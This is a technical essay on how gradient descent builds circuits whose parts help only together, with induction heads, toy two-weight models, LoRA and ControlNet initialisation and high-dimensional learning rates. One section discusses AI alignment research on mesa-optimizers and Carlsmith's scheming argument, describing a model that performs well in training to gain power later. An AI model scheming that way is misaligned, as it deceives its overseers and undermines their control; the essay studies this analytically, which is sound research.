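# Weak gradient signals and true coordination barriers in neural network training

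## Circuits whose parts help only when the others are there

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, sets these numbers in small steps, each of which should make the network slightly better at its task. But some of the computations that trained networks perform have several parts, and one part may bring no improvement until the others exist, so it is unclear what would lead gradient descent to build the first part. Networks do learn such computations, sometimes after a long stretch in which the loss hardly moves. It remains an open question whether the obstacle only delays training or can stop it altogether.

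### How training changes a network

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and its loss measures how badly it does with its present weights. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss on one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths.

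The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The calculation then repeats from the new position. Each slope measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed, so it does not reflect the benefit of a change that would help only after some large change elsewhere in the network.

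Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would take too long, so each step uses a small random sample called a minibatch. The minibatch gradient is correct on average but noisy at any single step, which is why the usual method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The noise also makes weights jitter in directions that the full gradient doesn't favor.

Engineers set a network's initial weights at random. If the weights all started at the same value, units in the same layer would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. A randomly initialized network has no working circuits, but among its millions of weights, some will by chance slightly favor a useful computation.

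### Two attention heads and one short text

The standard example of parts that need each other comes from the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing and the layers pass information to one another through it.

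An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. At each position, it computes a query from the vector there and compares it with a key from every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches, the more the head copies from that key's position. Separate weights determine what it copies. Each head works in only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to parts that do not overlap. A head in a later layer therefore benefits from an earlier head only if it reads the directions the earlier one writes to. Heads that connect this way and together carry out a recognisable computation form a circuit.

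The induction circuit consists of two such heads in different layers. It continues patterns that occurred earlier in the same text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the circuit promotes "sat". This description assumes for simplicity that every word is one token.

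The earlier layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. The vector at "sat" then records both "sat" and the preceding word, "cat". The later layer contains the induction head. At the final token, the second "cat", its query searches for positions whose preceding word is "cat". The key at "sat" matches because the previous-token head wrote that information there. The induction head attends to "sat" and copies it, which makes "sat" a more likely continuation.

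Neither head helps without the other, because the previous-token head writes labels into the residual stream and the induction head reads them to find a match. A single head can't do both jobs, since it can pick out an earlier token by its identity or position but not by the token next to it. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. The rule works for any A and B, including tokens in random order, so it is a general procedure rather than a memorised table of word pairs. It also appears to matter a great deal in practice, as Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as language models became much better at using earlier text.

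Each head here is a component, a part of the network that does one step of a computation. The two heads are partners, meaning that neither lowers the loss without the other. Joint formation is the development of both heads during training.

### Why the circuit should not form, and three explanations of why it does

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) ask why circuits form at all in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The post is mainly about small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, learn the general rule. Together, the two heads of the induction circuit lower the loss considerably, but neither helps without the other, and a randomly initialised network has neither. Naively, no gradient should encourage either head, so gradient descent should never find the circuit. On this reasoning, we would expect networks to learn only the sort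 of thing linear regression learns, where each weight improves the prediction a little by itself. Yet Olsson and colleagues found the abrupt change in language models of every size they looked at, provided the model had more than one layer.

"Two heads" also understates the amount of coordination, because several operations within and between the heads have to fit one another. According to the post, the previous-token head has to use information about position to find the right place and copy the identity of the word there. The induction head has to build its queries from the current word and its keys from whatever the previous-token head wrote, and what it copies has to come out at the end as the same word that went in.

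It is an assumption that neither head helps alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), which studied how the circuit forms by fixing some activations throughout training, qualifies this assumption with "presumably". It is probably not quite true in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues showed that transformers with a single attention layer already use heads that fetch one earlier word and adjust the prediction of the next word accordingly. A head that fetched the immediately preceding word could improve predictions somewhat in the same way.

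One of Nanda's three candidate explanations rests on that possibility, using an analogy with the evolution of the eye. A lens is useless without something that detects light, but a light-sensitive membrane is useful by itself, so the membrane can come first and the lens can develop around it. Similarly, one head of the circuit may be useful early on for some other reason, and the second head may then form to make use of it.

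Nanda tested this by training a two-layer transformer on sequences of random numbers in which one stretch repeats, such as 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, where 8 3 1 9 occurs twice. The model had to predict the repeated part. Because the numbers are random, the previous token carries no information about the next one, so a previous-token head cannot lower the loss by itself. The model learned the task anyway, with the familiar sudden drop in loss. Nanda had not checked that the network contained the standard induction circuit, but he argued that it must compose heads in some way, since a single head cannot select a token by its neighbour. The result shows that training can succeed even when the first part is not useful on its own. The eye story may still be right for ordinary language, where the previous word does carry information.

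Another possible explanation is luck. The weights might drift during training until the network happened to contain a half-formed previous-token head and a half-formed induction head that worked together somewhat. The pair would then lower the loss, and the gradient could finish the circuit. Nanda thought luck was unlikely to be enough by itself, because the circuit is complicated and must occupy a very small region of weight space. He also had evidence from a different network, trained on addition modulo 113, in which the final algorithm grew steadily long before performance on unseen examples improved. Chance alone would not be expected to produce such steady growth. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the published successor to the post, made this hidden progress its main theme.

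Nanda favoured an explanation inspired by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large random network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task on their own. In Nanda's version, each layer starts as a blend of many weak, partial components, and the network's output is an average over many weak circuits. Most of these circuits are useless, but a few lower the loss very slightly, and gradient descent strengthens those and suppresses the rest.

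Nanda's example is a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so it copies the previous token along with the others. In the cat example, its output would be one third "cat" at "sat", one quarter at "on", and one sixth at "mat". A later head that searched for traces of "cat" would therefore attend more to "sat" than to the words after it. The signal is poor, because the first "cat" itself carries a larger share, one half, and would attract even more attention. But any change that sharpened the first head's focus on the preceding token would improve the signal, so the first head now has a gradient too. Nanda suggested that the two gradients then reinforce each other, because every improvement in one head makes the other more useful and increases its gradient. One would expect such a loop to produce slow progress at first and a sudden drop in the loss later.

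Nanda labelled all of this speculation and warned that his explanations were "likely highly incomplete and could easily be totally wrong". He expected all three to be part of the picture, with the faint partial circuits mattering most, but he had little direct evidence for them. The post mentions Eric Michaud's observation that a network for modular addition, which ends up arranging its numbers in a circle, already shows something like a circle at initialisation if one looks along the right directions. That is suggestive, but it comes from one small network and concerns a different circuit. The post also describes the early gradients as "weak to non-existent", but the two cases have different consequences. Training can follow a weak gradient, and if Nanda's loop is right, following it makes it stronger, whereas a gradient of exactly zero gives training no direction. His favoured explanation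 therefore works only if the early gradients are weak but not zero.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

Some arguments in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, depend on which algorithms and goals training can reach. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They argued that, however well such an algorithm would perform, a method that proceeds by local improvements can find it only if performance rises at least approximately all the way along some path to it. They added that a significant portion of the algorithm might have to be present before any gains show, so how far training can stray from a steadily rising path was likely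 to be critical, though they did not claim to know how far that is.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the same reasoning to goals. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. He considers the idea that training might give a model long-term goals precisely because they would lead it to scheme and hence to score well. Naively, he notes, this would require a continuous path from the old goal to the new one, made of tiny weight changes that each raise the reward. He doubts that some of the usual stories meet this condition. For example, if a model is curious about things within a single training episode, it is not clear that slightly lengthening the horizon of its curiosity would make it scheme slightly more, especially if it still has no prospect of escaping modification within that horizon. The benefit may arrive only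 when the whole change is complete, and scheming might also require new machinery for reasoning about how to do it.

In a later part of the same work, *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection but doesn't treat it as decisive. He says it is hard to judge claims that small improvements cannot lead from one point to another in spaces with enormous numbers of dimensions, and he gives "you can't evolve eyes" as an example of an intuition that went wrong. The objection applies mainly to long-term goals that training creates because they produce scheming. It is much weaker against the possibility that a model acquires such a goal for some unrelated reason and only afterwards begins to scheme, which Carlsmith takes to be the more common story.

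The strength of the objection depends on what gradient descent does to a part whose partner is missing. If the gradient is weak but points the right way, the missing partner only makes training longer, and one can try to calculate how much longer. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in a simplified task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. If the gradient instead pushes the lone part away from its useful form, more training may not help.

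## Zero, weak and opposing gradients when the partner is missing

While its partner is missing, a component can receive a gradient that is zero, small but in the right direction, or in the wrong direction. Exact definitions distinguish these cases, and a model with two weights is enough to show where each kind of gradient leads.

### Three definitions

Let L be the average loss over the whole distribution that the training data come from, at the network's present weights. The push on a component is the negative of the gradient of L with respect to that component's weights, because gradient descent moves the weights that way. A component's useful form is the set of values its weights have in the finished circuit. While the partner is missing:

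- the component has a zero gradient if the push on it is exactly zero;
- it has a weak gradient if a small step along the push brings it closer to its useful form, but the push is much smaller than it would be with the partner in place;
- it has an opposing gradient if a small step along the push takes it further from its useful form.

It matters a great deal whether a missing partner has weights of zero or small random weights that do its job very badly.

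The definitions average the gradient over the data because the gradient from one minibatch includes sampling noise. Each minibatch may still slightly push a component whose average gradient is zero, but over time these random pushes favor no direction. Some minibatches will push a component with a weak gradient the wrong way.

### A model with two weights

Let a and b be the strengths of two components, for example how strongly the previous-token head writes its labels and how strongly the induction head reads them. The loss is

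L = ½(1 − ab)²

The circuit is finished when the product ab equals 1, for instance at a = b = 1. If either weight is zero, the loss is ½ whatever the value of the other, so neither component helps alone. The pushes are

push on a = b(1 − ab)

push on b = a(1 − ab)

At a = b = 0 both pushes are zero, so gradient descent never moves. When a = 0, the push on a is 0.01 if b = 0.01 and 1 if b = 1. A partner at one hundredth of its final strength therefore gives the component a weak gradient, which points in the right direction but has only one hundredth of the full push.

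Suppose the target is 3 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, so its average is still 1. At a = 0 and b = 0.01, a single example pushes a by either 0.03 or −0.01. Half of the examples push a the wrong way, but the average push is still 0.01 in the right direction. At a = b = 0, every example gives a push of zero, so SGD noise can't start training from there either.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived the two-weight model from a linear network, in which each unit only adds up weighted inputs. The network has a single hidden layer, a squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal size. If the weights start suitably aligned, learning splits into independent parts, one for each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs. Each part follows the gradient of a loss proportional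 to (s − ab)², where s is the strength of the correlation, and a and b are the strengths of the connections into and out of the hidden layer.

They also solved the equations. If a and b start out equal with product u₀, the time until the product reaches u is

t = (1/2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

where one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, for a small learning rate η. With s = 1, η = 0.01 and both weights starting at 0.01, the product reaches one half after about 460 steps. If b were fixed at 1 from the beginning, a would reach one half after about 70 steps. The missing partner therefore makes this stretch of training between six and seven times as long.

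The number of steps needed depends only mildly on the starting size. If both weights start at 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it rises only to about 1,400, because each weight grows by about 1% per step while both are small. This early growth barely changes the loss. After 200 steps from a start at 0.01, both weights are about seven times as large, but the loss has fallen only from 0.4999 to about 0.495. By step 600, the loss is below 0.01.

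In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, their formula roughly matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched those of a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. The formula assumes small steps along the exact average gradient, so it leaves out sampling noise.

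A further simplification is that a real component consists of many weights, most of which start out with values that have nothing to do with the circuit. The fuller equations in the same work cover this. For a single hidden unit with incoming weight vector a and outgoing weight vector b, and a single pattern of strength 1, they give

push on a's useful share = b's useful share − (a's useful share) × (squared length of b)

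The useful share of a vector is its component along the direction it needs to have. The first term is the push from the two-weight model. The second term arises because squared error penalizes the random output that a and b produce together. This penalty shrinks all of a, including its useful share.

Suppose both vectors have length 1, and the useful shares are 0.03 for a and 0.02 for b. The push on a's useful share is then 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, an opposing gradient. But b is shrinking for the same reason, and once its squared length falls to two thirds, the push on a's useful share is positive. It may turn positive sooner, since b's useful share is also growing. In this version the loss first falls as the random parts shrink, then stays nearly flat while the useful shares are small, and finally drops. A component that has an opposing gradient at the first step can therefore still end up in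 the finished circuit.

### A cost that pushes back

Suppose now that each component comes at a price. A half-built head might, for example, disturb other computations that share the residual stream. Adding a cost of 0.05 per unit of each weight's size gives

L = ½(1 − ab)² + 0.05|a| + 0.05|b|

For positive a, the push on a is b(1 − ab) − 0.05. While a is small, it is negative unless b exceeds about 0.05. If both weights start at 0.02, the push on each is about −0.03, and gradient descent with η = 0.01 brings both to zero in about 50 steps and holds them there. If both start at 0.1, the push on each is about 0.05, and they grow until they reach about 0.97. The loss is about 0.10 there and 0.50 at zero, so weights that start at 0.02 end at a much worse solution.

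The two weights can help each other across the threshold. Starting from a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, a rises immediately while b falls. By the time b reaches about 0.09, a is large enough to stop the fall, and then both grow. Roughly, two positive weights survive if their sum exceeds 0.1.

The barrier exists because near zero the circuit's benefit is the product ab, which is much smaller than either a or b. When a and b are both 0.02, the circuit lowers the loss by about 0.0004, while the penalty raises it by 0.002.

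Not every penalty has this effect. Weight decay usually penalizes the squares of the weights, which are also products of small numbers. With a penalty of 0.025 × (a² + b²), the penalty is only 0.00002 when both weights are 0.02, and the benefit outweighs it however small the two equal weights are. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves that in linear networks with weight decay, the point where all weights are zero is either a saddle or the best solution if there is one hidden layer, but is always a local minimum if there are more.

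A penalty that changes sign with the weights doesn't create the barrier either. If the extra term is 0.05(a + b), weights that start at 0.02 again decrease, but they pass through zero and continue to about a = b = −1, where their product is again close to 1 and the circuit works just as well. The barrier requires a penalty that rises on both sides of zero, or something else that keeps the component from changing sign. Engineers use penalties of the form |a| to make networks sparse, and some components, such as attention weights, can never be negative.

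### A partner with the wrong sign

Random initial weights have random signs, so half the time the partner works against the component at first. Suppose the model without any cost starts at a = 0.02 and b = −0.01. The push on a is about −0.01, away from 1, but the push on b is about 0.02. So b rises and crosses zero after about 55 steps, when a has fallen to about 0.017. After that the push on a is positive and both weights grow.

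When training starts from a = 0.01 and b = −0.02, a changes sign and training ends near a = b = −1. If we measured progress by the distance from a = 1, we would say that a faced an opposing gradient all along, even though it was moving toward an equally useful form. An opposing gradient must therefore be defined as one that pushes a component away from every useful form it could take.

Training gets stuck when the two weights are exactly opposite, such as a = 0.01 and b = −0.01. Each weight pulls the other towards zero at the same rate, and both converge to 0. These starts form a single line through the origin in Saxe and colleagues' diagram of the dynamics. A random start has probability zero of lying exactly on the line, and training from any start off it eventually gets away. Starts close to the line take longer, as the following step counts show for η = 0.01 and the loss without a cost.

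| Start of a | Start of b | Initial push on a | Steps until ab = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fixed at 1 | 1 | about 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | about 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 460 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 1,400 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | about 530 |
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | −0.0099 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | never |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

The sign of the initial gradient poorly predicts the outcome here. A start whose gradient initially points the wrong way can do much better than one with a weak gradient in the right direction.

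### Starting from zero on purpose

Engineers often deliberately set one of two multiplied factors to zero. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to adapt a trained model to a new task efficiently, leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. The standard method starts A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

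The gradient on A contains B as a factor, and the gradient on B contains A. Because B starts at zero, A has a zero gradient at the first step, while B has one of ordinary size. After that step B is no longer zero, so A has a gradient too. In the two-weight model this corresponds to a = 0 and b = 0.5, with a in the role of B and b in the role of A. The push on a is 0.5 and the push on b is zero. A single step with η = 0.01 takes a to 0.005, and from then on b also receives a small push.

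Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) point out in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that no learning occurs when both matrices start at zero, since both gradients remain zero. In their experiments on large language models, training succeeded with either matrix alone starting at zero, but starting B at zero gave better results on average, probably because it tolerates larger learning rates.

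*ALLoRA* (2024) describes the gradient on A as zero "during the first few steps". It is exactly zero only at the first step, then weak for some steps, and this weak gradient lets A start learning. The zero gradient can also mislead methods that rank weights by gradient size to decide which ones matter. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) observes that such a method scores every weight in A as zero if it computes the scores at the standard LoRA initialization, even though every change LoRA makes to the model passes through A.

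ControlNet uses the same technique in an image generator. In *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) wanted Stable Diffusion to follow an additional input, such as a sketch or an edge map. They kept the original network fixed, made a trainable copy of part of it, and connected the two through layers whose weights all start at zero. In their supplement, they work out what happens at the first training step. Each of these layers multiplies its input by its weights. The slope with respect to the weights therefore depends on the input and isn't zero, while the slope with respect to the input depends on the weights and is zero. As a result, the layer starts learning immediately, and whatever feeds into it starts learning one step later.

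ControlNet has two zero-initialized layers in a row, one where the additional input enters the copy and one where the copy's output leaves it. The copy also receives the ordinary image features, so its output isn't zero and the exit layer can learn. Once the exit layer's weights have changed, a gradient reaches the entrance layer too. Without the image features, both layers would be stuck, as at a = b = 0.

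The model still takes thousands of steps to learn to follow the sketch. Zhang and colleagues report that it starts following the sketch abruptly, typically between 5,000 and 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and at step 6,133 in one example. The zero gradients last only a step or so, so they cannot explain this delay. A weak gradient that slowly strengthens itself would produce a long delay followed by a jump, but so might other things. The evidence for the jump is a series of images generated at successive steps, which can't show whether the connecting layers had been growing steadily before it.

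### Dead units and unselected experts

A zero gradient is harder to escape if it extends over a whole region. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant when that total is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the weighted sum always lies between −3 and 3 and the constant is −5. The total is then negative on every example, so the unit always outputs zero. A slight change to the incoming weights leaves the output at zero, so their gradient is zero. The outgoing weights also have a zero gradient because they multiply an output of zero, as *The staircase property* (2021) proves for units that output zero on every input.

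In the two-weight model, almost any tiny displacement from a = b = 0 restores the gradient, but the dead unit's constant would have to rise by more than 2 before any example produced an output. Minibatch noise doesn't help, because every example gives the unit a gradient of exactly zero. The unit can recover if earlier layers change its inputs. Otherwise it stays dead, although a network usually has other units that could do the same work.

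Something similar happens in a mixture of experts, where a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An expert that the router doesn't select plays no part in the computation for that token, so its weights get zero gradient from it. An expert selected for one token in a thousand has a small but nonzero average gradient, but one that is never selected has an average gradient of zero and keeps its initial weights. The loss then contains no information about how well that expert would have done, so designers commonly add a separate loss term that spreads tokens across the experts.

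### Saddles, plateaus, local minima and vanishing gradients

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero for every weight in the network and at least one direction leads downhill. In the model without a cost, the point a = b = 0 is a saddle. The point a = 0, b = 0.5 is not a saddle, because only b has a zero gradient there.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, and you can tell little about its cause from the loss curve alone. The first 200 steps from a start at 0.01 are a plateau with a weak gradient, but the weights grow the whole time. A network at a = b = 0, or one stuck at zero with the cost of 0.05, has an equally flat curve that stays flat however long training continues.

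At a local minimum every small step raises the loss. In the model with the cost, a = b = 0 is a local minimum, and the opposing gradients around it push a and b back to zero. An opposing gradient on one component doesn't imply a local minimum nearby, since b can move in the right direction while a moves in the wrong one.

Gradients can vanish in deep networks because the training signal reaches an early layer only after passing back through all the later ones. If each of twenty layers halves the signal, about one millionth remains. A missing partner can look the same, since it also makes the gradient on a component very small. One could tell the two apart by setting the supposed partner to its finished form by hand. The component's gradient then returns to its normal size if the partner was missing, but remains small if the signal was fading over many layers.

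### Slowdown, practical wall and true wall

A missing partner only slows training if almost every starting point still leads to the circuit with feasible resources, though later than if the partner were already present. It is a practical barrier if the loss decreases along a path to the circuit, but following that path takes more time, data or numerical precision than is realistically available. It is a true barrier if the gradient around the starting point pushes the weights back, so that training never reaches the circuit from a whole region of starting points.

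A weak gradient can produce either a slowdown or a practical wall. The two-weight model shows only a slowdown, taking 460 steps instead of 70. Its training time grows only logarithmically as the starting size shrinks, so the start would have to be extremely small to create a practical wall. With three or more factors, the time grows much faster.

Noise can also make a weak gradient a barrier in practice. Suppose the rest of the network pushes a component at random, with a standard deviation of 1 per example, while a steady push p points the right way. After N examples, the random pushes add up to about √N and the steady push to pN, so the steady push starts to dominate when N exceeds 1/p². For p = 0.01, this takes 10,000 examples. For p = 10⁻⁹, it takes 10¹⁸, which is infeasible unless the partner grows in the meantime and increases p.

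Limited numerical precision can also stop a weight from moving when its gradient isn't zero. Computers usually store a weight as a 32-bit number, and near 1 these numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of one millionth, each step should change the weight by 0.00000001, but rounding removes the whole change. More precise arithmetic would fix this problem.

How much a weak gradient slows training also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by its recent typical size. If the gradient is weak but consistent, this division largely cancels the weakness. In the two-weight model, training with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 would go from 0.01 to the halfway point in fewer than 100 steps. If noise dominates the gradient,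 its typical size is the size of the noise, so the steady part remains small after the division. Adam doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, and it applies an opposing gradient in the same way as a helpful one.

The model with the cost has a true barrier for starts around 0.02. How often that barrier stops the circuit from forming depends on how many candidate pairs the network has. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly one pair in 2,500 starts beyond the threshold. A network with a single candidate pair would almost always fail. A network with 10,000 interchangeable pairs would have about four that can grow, and all 10,000 would fail in only about 2% of random initialisations, even though each pair faces the same barrier. This calculation assumes that any pair could form the circuit and that the weights start out independent, which is much easier to arrange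 in a model than to verify in a transformer.

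## Chance correlations in high dimensions and how fast they grow

A weak gradient can build a circuit only if the starting weights give it something to strengthen. The usual reassurance, that networks have an enormous number of weights, combines two largely unrelated claims. The overlap claim is that random weights always correlate a little with any useful direction, so a component almost never starts from exactly nothing. This follows from geometry, and one can calculate how much it helps. The downhill claim is that a loss depending on very many weights nearly always falls in some direction, so training rarely gets stuck. This is a conjecture about the shape of the loss, and it has counterexamples.

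### How large a chance overlap is

Suppose a component reads its input through d weights, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, and works best when that vector points in one particular direction. Its starting overlap is the cosine of the angle between the initial vector and that direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. If we turn the coordinate axes so that the useful direction is the first axis, the overlap is the first of the vector's d coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and a random vector favors no axis, so the average squared overlap is 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.01 for d = 10,000, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

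A higher dimension makes each chance overlap smaller, but having more units makes the best overlap larger. The best of n independent units has an overlap of about √(2 ln n / d). For n = d = 1,000 this gives 0.12, slightly above the true average of about 0.10. The logarithm grows so slowly that adding units soon stops being a practical way to offset a higher dimension. At d = 10,000 the best of 1,000 units has an overlap of about 0.04, and getting back to 0.12 would take 10³⁰ units.

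The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so if one head writes to a random direction and a later head reads from another random direction, the two typically overlap by about 0.04.

### How long a faint overlap takes to grow

The two-weight model extends to K parts that all have to be in place:

L = ½(1 − a₁a₂…a_K)²

The push on each part is the product of all the others, times a factor that stays close to 1 until the circuit is nearly finished. If every part starts at the same small strength ε, each grows at the rate a^(K−1). With two parts the rate is a itself, so growth is exponential and takes a time of about ln(1/ε). With three parts the rate is a² and the time is about 1/ε. For any K above two, it is about

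t = ε^−(K−2) / (K−2)

One unit of time is again 1/η steps.

| Number of parts | Time from ε = 0.1 | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 330 | 330,000 | 330 million |

With a learning rate of 0.01 and an initial overlap of 0.01, learning takes 460 steps for a circuit with two parts, 10,000 for three, and 500,000 for four. Raising d from 10,000 to a million cuts the typical overlap from 0.01 to 0.001. Learning then takes 1.5 times as long for two parts, ten times as long for three, and a hundred times as long for four. A missing partner therefore slows learning only mildly in a two-part circuit, but it can make a circuit with four or five parts impractical to learn.

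Most of the time passes while the parts are at their weakest. The first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes half of the total time with three parts and three quarters with four.

Extra width helps by raising the best starting overlap. If the parts start at 0.04 instead of 0.01, the time for four parts falls from 5,000 to about 300, provided that the four parts that start with high overlap by chance can work together. For two parts it falls only from 4.6 to 3.2. *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) agrees about the two-part case in a more realistic network. It studies phase retrieval, which means recovering a hidden direction from data that reveal only the square of each input's position along it. The average loss then depends on the square of the overlap, so growth follows the two-part law. The paper derives a formula for the number of examples needed at any width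 and finds that extra units speed up learning by at most a constant factor.

Weak initial correlations can also grow in networks that train all their weights at once. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained two-layer networks on a target that depends on two hidden directions of the input, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each network had learned whichever direction it captured less well. Over the first 200 updates, the average score across fifty random starts rose from 0.028 to 0.986, while the loss stayed near its initial value. A new output layer fitted to the network's features would have had an error of 0.829 at the start and 0.455 after those updates, so the features had become useful well before the loss reflected it. However, these runs started from very small weights and used the exact average gradient, which leaves out the noise that real training has to overcome.

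### What sampling noise costs

Early in training, the random variation in the gradient from individual examples is much larger than the average gradient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how this affects training in a simple setting. The input has d random coordinates, the correct answer depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction, and training has to turn the weights of a single unit towards that direction. Each step of online SGD uses one fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

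The average loss then depends only on the overlap m between the unit's weights and the hidden direction. The information exponent k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of this loss at m = 0. If the loss has a slope there, k is 1. If it is flat but curves downward, k is 2, and if the curvature is also zero, k is at least 3. When m is small, the gradient with respect to m is proportional to m^(k−1), which is the same growth law as for k parts, even though only one unit is learning.

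Let δ be the step size. Each example moves the overlap m by about (δ/d) × m^(k−1) in the right direction, plus a random amount of about δ/d. After T steps, one per example, the random amounts add up to about δ√T/d, which exceeds the starting overlap of 1/√d unless T stays below about d/δ². But for k of 3 or more, the movement in the right direction takes about (d/δ) × d^((k−2)/2) steps to increase the overlap substantially. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at most about d^(−(k−2)/2), and at the largest such δ, T is about d^(k−1). Training needs this many examples because the steps must be small enough for the noise to average out.

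Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, online SGD needs on the order of d examples when k is 1, d log d when k is 2, and d^(k−1) when k is 3 or more. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, it needs 10,000 examples for k = 1, about 90,000 for k = 2, 100 million for k = 3 and 1 trillion for k = 4. Under the growth law without noise, k = 3 would need only about a million examples, so noise multiplies the number needed by a hundred.

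A small change to the task can change k. If x is the input's position along the hidden direction and inputs are standard Gaussian, the average of x times the target is 3 for the target x³ and 0 for x³ − 3x. A unit with a faint overlap therefore gets a direct signal from x³, for which k is 1, but none from x³ − 3x, for which k is 3. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 30,000 examples per dimension on x³ − 3x, almost all of them to reach a noticeable overlap. When the unit started at an overlap of 0.5, 500 examples per dimension were plenty.

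The sign of the starting overlap matters too. If k is even, a unit with a negative overlap converges to the exact opposite of the hidden direction, which works equally well. If k is odd and at least 3, the push is positive on both sides of zero, so a negative overlap rises towards zero and stalls as the push vanishes. This affects half of all random starts, which is one reason to use more than one unit. The problem is worse if the unit's fixed nonlinearity has the wrong sign for the task, because the push then points back to zero from both sides. Ben Arous and colleagues argue that no number of examples polynomial in d is enough in that case. The two-weight model could recover from a wrong sign because the other weight could change, but here the nonlinearity is fixed.

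For phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated the leading effect of the noise and found that it does not speed up a unit's escape from the flat region and can hinder it. In their equation, a small overlap grows at the rate 4(1 − 6γ) − 2γΔ, where γ is the learning rate and Δ is the variance of the random errors in the answers. With γ = 0.1, the rate is 1.6 when the answers have no errors and negative once Δ exceeds 8. The average gradient still points the right way then, but the noise adds irrelevant components to the weights faster than the average gradient adds relevant ones. Lowering the learning rate enough makes the growth rate positive again.

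### Tasks that reward each part as it arrives

The information exponent describes tasks that give no credit until the whole combination is in place. Many tasks are kinder. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets for inputs made up of d numbers, each +1 or −1, of which only three matter:

- z₁z₂z₃
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

A method that only reweights fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either the sum or the bare product. A two-layer network trained with SGD can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn the bare product from that few. The bare product is a parity function, and its weak signal is calculated in the next section.

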